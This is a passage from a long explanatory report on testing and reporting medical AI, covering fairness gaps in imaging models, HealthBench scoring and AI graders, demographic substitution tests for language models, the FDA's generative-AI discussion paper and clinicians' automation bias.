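Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem with costs. The software they studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a subgroup table based on costs would have looked fair. To detect this kind of bias, testers need a reference standard that does not depend on the care patients received, such as new readings by several experts. Biopsies provide such a standard only if doctors are equally likely to order them for every group.

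**Demographic shortcuts.** Image models can detect some patient traits better than doctors can. Using 480 Boston X-rays, Yang and colleagues found that information inside CheXzero could be used to identify female patients with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists were only slightly better than chance at identifying race.

A model can use such information to guess who is ill. Suppose 20% of older patients and 4% of younger patients in the training data have an enlarged heart. An X-ray shows signs that are four times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it. For an older patient, the odds of having the condition rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a risk of 50%. For a younger patient, they rise from 1:24 to 1:6, a risk of 14%. At a threshold of 30%, the model flags only the older patient, although both X-rays show the same signs.

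These risks are correct at the original hospital. At another hospital, where 20% of younger patients also have the condition, the younger patient's risk would be 50%, but the model would still estimate it at 14%.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models containing more demographic information had larger performance gaps. For age and the "no finding" label, the correlation was 0.82. This is consistent with models using demographic information as a shortcut but does not prove it, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Removing demographic information can be a mistake when a trait directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

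### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

The same 2024 study tested whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic labels and six training methods, some designed to reduce performance gaps. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

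In Boston, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Some of the special methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Models with a high AUROC in Boston still tended to do well at the other hospitals, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic that the team examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

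Performance gaps can appear when a model is used at a new hospital, because the change can affect groups differently. For example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared sick men and women there at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points. A report giving only the Stanford results would have been accurate but misleading for a hospital in Boston.

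On average, models chosen for containing the least demographic information were fairer elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Alongside subgroup results, a developer could report how much demographic information a model contains, but this measure cannot replace a test at the hospital that will use the model.

Newer work has not eliminated performance gaps between groups of patients. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method that creates artificial medical images to improve results for underrepresented groups. On three outside datasets, the method improved some fairness measures but worsened others. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 11 compared groups of mothers. Five of the 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or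 stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 studies had tested a remedy prospectively.

### Gaps that demographic tables miss

A model that works equally well for men and women can still fail for a particular disease, scanner or hospital. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a competition for skin lesion software in which the best program's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on more realistic data. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult. Performance can also vary with the severity of disease, as in the earlier example of early and advanced tumors.

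Equipment can affect a model's performance more than patient demographics do. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared a brain scan model's results by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer. The main gaps were between scanner manufacturers, on two types of MRI, probably because most training scans came from Siemens machines. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes a kidney MRI model that did worse on scanners not made by GE.

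A system's performance can drop enough in a new setting to make it useless. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes software for diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60% to 80% and its specificity fell as low as 14%, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer images. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside hospitals.

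Reports can include separate results for known factors such as these, but testers may not think of every important group or have the data to identify it. The clustering program that Bissoto and colleagues used can find such groups automatically. For their enlarged-heart model, the method works as follows:

1. Train the model on 178,684 chest X-rays and use it to predict the risk for each of another 22,263.
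2. Run the second set of X-rays through CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to get a numerical description of each one. Compress these descriptions.
3. Sort the X-rays into 15 groups with similar descriptions and similar predicted risks. The program does this by maximizing Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ, where i is an X-ray, j is a group, z is the description, ŷ is the prediction, and γ controls how much the prediction counts.
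4. Assign 22,281 new X-rays to these groups without using their diagnoses.
5. Use the diagnoses to calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in each group. Compare each group with all other X-rays, correcting for the number of comparisons.
6. Look for characteristics that are unusually common or rare in each group, such as a pacemaker or a high body mass index.

Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics. In a group containing many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. A second version of the search, which used a medical image model instead of CLIP, found a group in which many patients also had fluid around the lungs and sensitivity was 11%.

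The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it can put nearly all the high-risk predictions in one group. The model will then flag almost everyone in that group, whatever else the patients have in common. In the most extreme group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 2%. This was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other X-rays, so the wide range of sensitivities overstates the study's evidence for hidden differences in how well the model ranks patients by risk.

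The method passed a test with a known answer. Bissoto and colleagues added vertical lines and hospital tags to X-rays, mostly those of patients with the disease, and the method correctly separated the four possible combinations. The test was easy because the marks had a strong effect on the model.

In the real data, the model performed poorly on one group that contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining it to do better on this group raised balanced accuracy for pacemaker patients from 70.0% to 73.2%, but 200 test images are too few to rule out chance. Other groups had no obvious explanation. Two contained many patients with medical devices such as tubes, but sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other.

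Automatic discovery is therefore useful for finding possible problems, which a separate test should confirm. A report should describe how the program formed the groups and whether it used the model's predictions to do so. It should also include groups on which the model fails for unknown reasons, because a hospital can still send similar patients' X-rays to a specialist.

### The dispute over remedies

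Suppose a model finds 90% of sick men and 80% of sick women. A developer could make these rates equal by discarding one in nine of the model's correct flags for men. The model would then miss 10 more of every 100 sick men without finding any more sick women. Researchers call this leveling down, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues question whether it is ethical.

The case for equalizing performance is stronger when the loss is small. In Boston, Yang and colleagues could often reduce gaps greatly with little loss of AUROC. But the models with smaller gaps in error rates often had larger gaps in calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict between fairness measures is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues therefore plot the smallest achievable gap at each level of accuracy so that hospitals can choose a compromise. They also want hospitals to keep monitoring each group's results.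 A report on an equalized model should give every group's results before and after the change, because the size of the gap does not show whether the model improved for women or got worse for men.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, which Sung and colleagues favored for tuberculosis screening in Uganda. A lower threshold for women would find more of those who are sick but also cause more false alarms, without changing the results for men. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold before retraining a model, since most of the race gaps they found were in error rates and not in AUROC, though they did not test whether separate thresholds would work. Checking the threshold requires reports to give each group's AUROC, along with its sensitivity and false alarm rate at the shared threshold.

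Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to setting a separate threshold for each group because small groups provide too little data to set one accurately. Dividing patients by two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and three types of insurance would require 96 thresholds. Race is also partly a social category, and patients may describe theirs differently over time. In the United States, hospitals would probably also have to examine a system with race-based thresholds under the nondiscrimination rule. Basing thresholds on how staff took the image avoids some of these problems. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

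A third group of researchers wants better data. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that adjusting thresholds can correct for differences in age or disease rates, but not for diagnoses that are wrong more often in one group, which may require experts to label the images again. These researchers want reports to describe who is in the data, which diseases they have and how the labels were made. Kunwor and colleagues found that as few as ten labeled examples of each category of skin condition could recover most of the accuracy of models trained on a wide range of skin images. Many clinics could label that many images, but Kunwor and colleagues have not tested the approach in practice.

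More balanced data do not always help. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some image models on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and the median gap in false alarm rates was 9.6 points, compared with 9.2 for publicly available models. But they balanced only the first stage of training, and the final classifiers still learned from ordinary data. Changing the model's design may also help the worst-served patients without making results worse for others. In *DuetMoE*, Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) combined components suited to different groups with clinical information about each patient. This raised the 25th-percentile score within groups by up to 11.5 points on one measure of how well software outlines structures in an image.

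*One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that equal performance across groups may often be impossible, and that developers should instead supply something like the leaflet in a box of medicine. It would give results for each group, describe the training data and warn about underrepresented patients. A leaflet for DeepDerm could have included its result in the Stanford test, where it missed more than three-quarters of the cancers on dark skin. Clinics could then have avoided using it for patients with dark skin, but those patients would still have needed a better model or a dermatologist.

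## How tests of medical language models should be reported

Reports on language models need details that would be pointless for AI that reads medical images. A biopsy can't show whether a language model's advice was right, and two quite different answers to the same question may both be good. The model's answer can also change from one day to the next for reasons unrelated to the patient. The TRIPOD-LLM and CHART reporting guidelines already cover some of the details needed.

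### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Some tasks have definite answers. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, reviewed nine studies in which models extracted facts such as tumor size from breast cancer pathology reports. The best model in each study was right 87.7% to 97.4% of the time. Shankar and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because the studies extracted different facts and counted correct answers differently. Accuracy was also above 95% for structured items but only 63.8% for tumor location in one study, so a report should give accuracy for each item.

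To test a model's health advice, somebody has to list what a good answer contains, and a person or program has to judge each answer against that list. A report should include the list, along with who wrote it and who or what judged the answers.

Most language models generate text partly at random, so their answers vary between runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study that repeated identical requests to an AI agent doing clinical work. The agent's decision changed in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests overall, in 2.2% of those about intensive care and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Another study it cites found that accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs even when models were set to give fixed outputs. Testers should therefore ask each question several times, state how many, and report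 the spread of results as well as the average.

Results also depend on the wording of the request, called the prompt. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models became less accurate when patients described the same illness in their own voices, so a test that uses only doctors' tidy summaries may overstate how well a chatbot will serve the public. Settings, such as whether the model reasons at length before it answers, can also make a large difference. Young and Matthews gave the same pain cases to many models under different settings, and the share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose for the same patient ranged from 6% to 93%. Some of that range may come from differences in prompt format and in the software that ran the models. A report should include the complete prompt, with any standing instructions that a product adds without showing the user, and list the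 settings.

The model behind a chatbot can change within months. OpenAI gave free users of ChatGPT one model in March 2026 and a better one in May, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). A study of "ChatGPT" from April and another from June may therefore have tested different systems. Reports should give the model's exact identifier, the company that ran it and the dates of the test. Young and Matthews went further with most of the online models, tying each to a single provider, blocking automatic substitutes and saving the time of every request.

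A model may recall the answers to published test questions from its training data instead of working them out. Using recent questions partly addresses this. *LiveMedBench* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that draws on online consultations and is designed to avoid this contamination. But later models may be trained on those questions too, so a report should state when its questions became public and, if the developer discloses it, when the model's training data end. Unpublished questions are safer, though other researchers cannot check them until the testers release them.

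### How HealthBench works

The best-known test of health advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practice in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It contains 5,000 conversations, some generated with language models and others taken from tests in which people tried to make a model fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, uncertainty and global health. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply.

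Physicians wrote a rubric, or marking scheme, for each conversation. There are 48,562 criteria in all, an average of about ten per conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of the benchmark, explain the scoring. Each criterion describes something a reply might contain and carries points, positive for good content and negative for errors or dangers. The score for a conversation is

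(points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

Suppose a user has crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking which medicines they take and 5 for plain language, and takes off 8 for suggesting they drive to the hospital. A reply that recommends an ambulance in plain language but adds that driving is fine scores 7 points (10 + 5 − 8) out of a possible 20, or 35%. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, with anything below zero raised to zero.

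OpenAI also publishes results for a "Hard" set of 1,000 difficult conversations and a "Consensus" version, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI gives these scores for three of its models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

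A company could accurately advertise GPT-5's HealthBench score as 46%, 67% or 96%, depending on the version of the benchmark, so a report has to name the version. GPT-4o's reported score of zero doesn't show how far below zero its average may have been, because negative averages are reported as zero.

### How well the AI grader agrees with doctors

Marking thousands of replies by hand for every new model would be slow and expensive, so another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each criterion is met. To check GPT-4.1's marking, OpenAI asked doctors to make the same kind of decision. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments, made by 186 of the 262 doctors. Usually two doctors judged the same reply on the same criterion, and in 22.5% of cases the doctors did not all agree.

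OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with doctors using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met." The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of criteria really met that it marks as "met." The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. Averaging the two matters because the doctors marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met," for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

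GPT-4.1, used as a grader, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians scored 0.672 against one another on the same measure, so the grader matched doctors about as well as they matched each other. This is a fair argument for using it, but the doctors' own agreement is a modest standard. They disagreed most about whether a reply had sought enough context (30% of cases), and they also disagreed about emergency referrals (26%), where a mistake could be especially dangerous.

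Selecting doctors more carefully would not reduce their disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some doctors being stricter than others, and 15.8% to the criterion. Most of the rest depended on the particular reply. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases could reduce disagreement, although these flaws explain only about 3% of it.

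The check also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, while most of the benchmark's criteria belong to a single conversation. Agreement with doctors on the general criteria does not guarantee agreement on the rest. When *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemma-4-31B, the new grader agreed with doctors almost as well on the general criteria (0.698) but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific ones. It scored one model 6.4 points lower on the Consensus version than OpenAI had published, though some of that difference may come from the model having written new replies. *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same grader.

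An AI grader can also agree with doctors on most criteria and still be consistently harsher. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations that include images, three AI graders each scored 0.81 to 0.83 for agreement with a panel of doctors, where 1 is perfect. Yet the doctors gave the same replies 59.5% of the points on average, while GPT-5 gave them 49.3%. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a wellness benchmark on which changing the grader shifted the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

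When a language model grades the answers, the report should name the grader and its version, print its instructions, and state how closely it agrees with doctors and how closely doctors agree with one another, measured on criteria like those in the test. It should also give the average scores from the grader and from the doctors, because agreement alone can hide a harsh or lenient grader. When the grader and the tested model come from the same company, as when OpenAI uses HealthBench on its own models, a second grader from another company would show whether the choice of grader affects the result.

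### What a HealthBench score leaves out

A rubric can penalize only the errors that its authors thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how much this matters on a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations:

1. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reply to each question.
2. A second model inserted one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to give a drug, and left the rest of the reply alone. There were 13 types of error.
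3. The grader scored both versions with the original rubric.
4. Twelve reviewers, among them doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

The original reply and the damaged version most often tied. Counting ties as half, the probability that the original scored higher was 0.599, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. It scored higher most of the time for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, although the reviewers had no doubt that these could harm patients. In one example from the paper, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score.

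Because the errors were planted, the experiment does not measure how often models make such mistakes, but it does mean that a high score can't rule them out. A longer rubric helps only if the new criteria mention the fact that is wrong. For pairs that the rubric had scored equally, Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Nobody checked whether those flags were false alarms or real errors by o3.

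The problem may get worse if developers train models on rubrics, as some already do. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that such training can make replies more complete but less factual. HealthBench rewards completeness directly but detects a false statement only if a criterion covers it.

Rubrics also contain assumptions about local medicine. Hisada and colleagues had Japanese physicians adapt 79 HealthBench conversations, for instance by changing emergency numbers, drug names and blood pressure guidelines. The adapted rubrics reversed 17.7% of the plain translation's verdicts on criteria that had changed. Regrading alone reversed 7.3%, so the adaptation probably accounts for about 10 percentage points. The models stayed in roughly the same order, so a company could truthfully say its model ranked first in both versions even if the translated test misjudged some of its advice. Reports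 should state which country's medical practice the rubric is based on.

An average can also hide occasional bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance. A patient usually asks a question only once, so the worst of several replies is as relevant to safety as the mean.

In 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. The company announced that GPT-5.4 had outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Real questions are an improvement, but Farrow and colleagues found that the new rubrics averaged 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 in their HealthBench sample. The scores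 also barely distinguished damaged replies from original ones.

OpenAI also has evidence that does not depend on rubrics. In June 2026, it reported that a panel of physicians who reviewed 3,500 replies had rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians, who could use the internet but not AI. In *MedRealMM*'s consultations with images, however, physicians who had time to deliberate scored higher than the best model. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models, cases and scoring methods. OpenAI also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. A hospital would need to know the actual rates, because a 71% fall could be from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%.

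### An independent benchmark and current scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, runs MLCR-AA, a benchmark of questions about medical records. A reply passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy (98.9%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the highest completeness (64.8%), according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The leading models therefore seldom contradicted the record but often left out relevant information.

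This test has an advantage over HealthBench because it checks replies against the record. If a model misstates a dose that is in the record, the reply fails, even if nobody foresaw that mistake. But the test covers a narrower skill. A model could summarize every drug in a record correctly and still give the patient poor advice about what to do next.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a broader index of health and medical work. According to its *Todos los índices de capacidades*, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in autumn 2026 with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52. These scores cannot be compared with GPT-5's 67% on HealthBench because the tasks and scoring differ. The lower figures therefore do not mean that models have become worse.

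### Changing only the patient's identity

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats accuracy and stability under changes to the patient's race or sex as separate properties, and testers have to measure both. Stability is unusually easy to test in language models because a tester can submit a case, change only the patient's stated race or sex, and submit it again. Real patients always differ in other ways too, so the effect of race or sex is harder to isolate.

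*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), reports the largest such test. They tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, with 32 versions of each, as AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* describes. One version gave no social information, and the other 31 added details such as race, income, housing or gender identity. The models answered several questions about each version, giving more than 1.7 million answers in total.

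The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and basic tests or none more often for patients with lower incomes. With so many answers, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, so the size of these gaps matters more than their p-values, and a sixfold difference is large. Comparing the models' answers with doctors' judgments also shows which of two different answers was wrong, which comparing patient groups alone cannot do.

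Young and Matthews found much less bias in a test from November 2026. They presented acute and chronic pain cases with patients of four races and both sexes, and either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. Their main study tested 24 combinations of model and settings, covering 17 models. None of its 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In 50 cases written by a clinical expert, from the Q-Pain collection, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 10-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons.

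The total of 1,386 comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nearly half (672) came from only six cases. With six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so no single comparison could remain significant after correction across seven identities, however biased the model was. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 50 Q-Pain cases. The results for opioids were also less precise than those for pain ratings. An initial study of four smaller models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often they recommended a strong opioid.

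Equal treatment was not always good treatment. In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the expert recommended offering the opioid at the low dose. A configuration that recommended the high dose in 93% of its responses therefore differed from the expert's answer almost every time, even if it did so equally for all patients.

The two studies are compatible. Omar and colleagues tested older models on a wider range of decisions and identities, including homelessness and sexual orientation, which Young and Matthews did not examine. Young and Matthews also cite a study of emergency triage in which models harmfully changed patients' priority because of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not because of race. Anyone who reports that a model is "unbiased" should therefore name the decisions and identities they tested.

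Substitution tests are also easy to misread because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of recommending an opioid each time it is asked, regardless of who the patient is. If a tester submits each request once for a Black patient and once for a white patient, the two answers will differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even though the model is unbiased. Half of those differences will favor each patient. To avoid this mistake, testers can repeat identical requests and measure how often the answers change, which is the model's noise floor. They should report that rate next to the rate at which answers change when the patient's identity is changed, along with the net difference between the groups.

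Young and Matthews cite one study in which mentioning demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions, and another in which noise floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The two studies used different tasks, but readers cannot interpret the 20.3% without the noise floor for the same questions and models.

If a test uses only one name for each group, a model's reaction to that name may be mistaken for a reaction to the group. Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex in their own cases and ten in the Q-Pain cases, and they recommend that others use several. Even then, the test covers only labels and names, not the way patients tell their story. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, that alone lowered the models' accuracy, although the patients stated neither race nor income.

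### When a different answer is correct

Some changes to a patient's identity should change the model's answer. A 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, unlike a man of the same age. A homeless patient with diabetes may need a treatment plan that doesn't require a refrigerator. But a patient with a broken thighbone needs pain relief whatever their race, and a sprained ankle is no reason for a mental health assessment, whatever the patient's sexual orientation.

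A patient characteristic is relevant to a decision if good evidence shows that it changes the likelihood of a disease or the safety, benefit or practicality of a treatment. The same characteristic can be relevant to one decision but not another. For example, sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry, so ancestry can reasonably affect how soon a doctor considers it, but it is no reason to give less pain relief once the diagnosis is known. The evidence also has to be current. One study cited by Young and Matthews found that four commercial models had all repeated discredited beliefs about biological differences between races.

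Clinicians should make this judgment before the test, because afterward it is tempting to find a medical excuse for any difference. For each case, they can mark which changes of identity should affect the answer and how. The report can then count unjustified changes and missed ones separately. A model that ignored identity altogether would score perfectly on a test made up only of cases like the broken thighbone, even though it would omit the pregnancy test when one was needed. Including some cases where the answer ought to change would expose this failure.

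### What the FDA is considering

By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some kind of AI, but none with generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, according to MedTech Dive. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate generative AI devices. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and creates no duties for companies. The FDA says on the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing any policy changes. It accepted comments until October 19.

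*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes the ideas behind the paper's 26 questions. The FDA would judge risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does, which ranges from giving information to directing a clinician's action, acting under supervision, and acting on its own. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that explains a diet sheet would be low on both scales, and one that adjusts insulin doses unsupervised would be high on both.

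Before sale, a device would undergo a "competency assessment," an idea the FDA took from the training and licensing of doctors. In the first part, benchmarking, the company would use standard, reusable tests to measure the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. The second part, clinical confirmation, would look for problems that benchmarks miss. A company might run the device on past patients' data, use it silently in a hospital, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its output or carry out a prospective study. The FDA does not think every device will need a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is also considering whether independent organizations could run benchmarks and look after the test data.

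Many devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company developed. The device maker may know little about how that model was trained or when it will change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file this information with the agency, and device makers could then refer to it in their applications. Filing would not mean the FDA had approved the model, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. The agency would keep the files confidential, so they would not help hospitals or outside researchers.

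The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Companies could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of output and watch for declining performance. The case for this is good because nobody can test every question users might ask, and the model may change after the test. But patients would bear the risk while companies gathered the evidence. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade for some devices and that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to use it. An attorney quoted by MedTech Dive thinks the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to report how their devices perform.

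Critics of the testing plan mainly object that it does not say what would count as passing. Lenz argues that a company must first define what its device should do, and that the FDA does not explain how to turn that definition into pass marks for software whose output varies. She thinks this question should come before any discussion of test methods. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency does not specify how much evidence it would want at each level of risk, or how those levels relate to existing medical device classes. The agency also leaves open which generative AI tools count as devices. Covington warns that formal policy could be years away.

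A doctor's licensing exam is useful only if dangerous candidates tend to fail it. Experiments by Farrow and colleagues suggest that current benchmarks often cannot distinguish a sound answer from one with a harmful mistake, which further weakens the comparison with such an exam. Before accepting a benchmark as evidence, the FDA could require its makers to insert known errors into good answers and publish the share that the scoring detects, separately for wrong doses, missed emergencies and other serious mistakes.

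## Whether clinicians catch the errors of AI systems

The FDA's ideas on generative AI, the US exemption for some decision support and the EU AI Act's oversight rules all rely on clinicians usually noticing when software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do notice by deliberately showing them wrong output.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong output

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

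| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones, not to unaided readings, so the gap combines the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of incorrect ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated, so the results cannot be applied directly to practice. Radiologists who use a real product for months might learn when to distrust it, or they might stop checking it because it is nearly always right.

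A larger experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure how clinicians performed without AI. In it, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, clinicians would do better with AI than without it only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 20%).

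Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had up to six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they scored about 28 points lower on those. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether the misled group did worse than it would have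 without AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a language model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions that CORA got right from those it got wrong:

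| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The physicians improved from 71% to 83% overall because CORA was right seven times out of eight. When it was wrong, they did worse than they had on their own, and none of those whose first answer was wrong corrected it. Readers would not learn this from a report that gave only the overall improvement.

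### Whether explanations, warnings or experience help

If clinicians could see why a system reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations still did 9.1 points worse than they had unaided. This was 2.3 points better than with biased output alone, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

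*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

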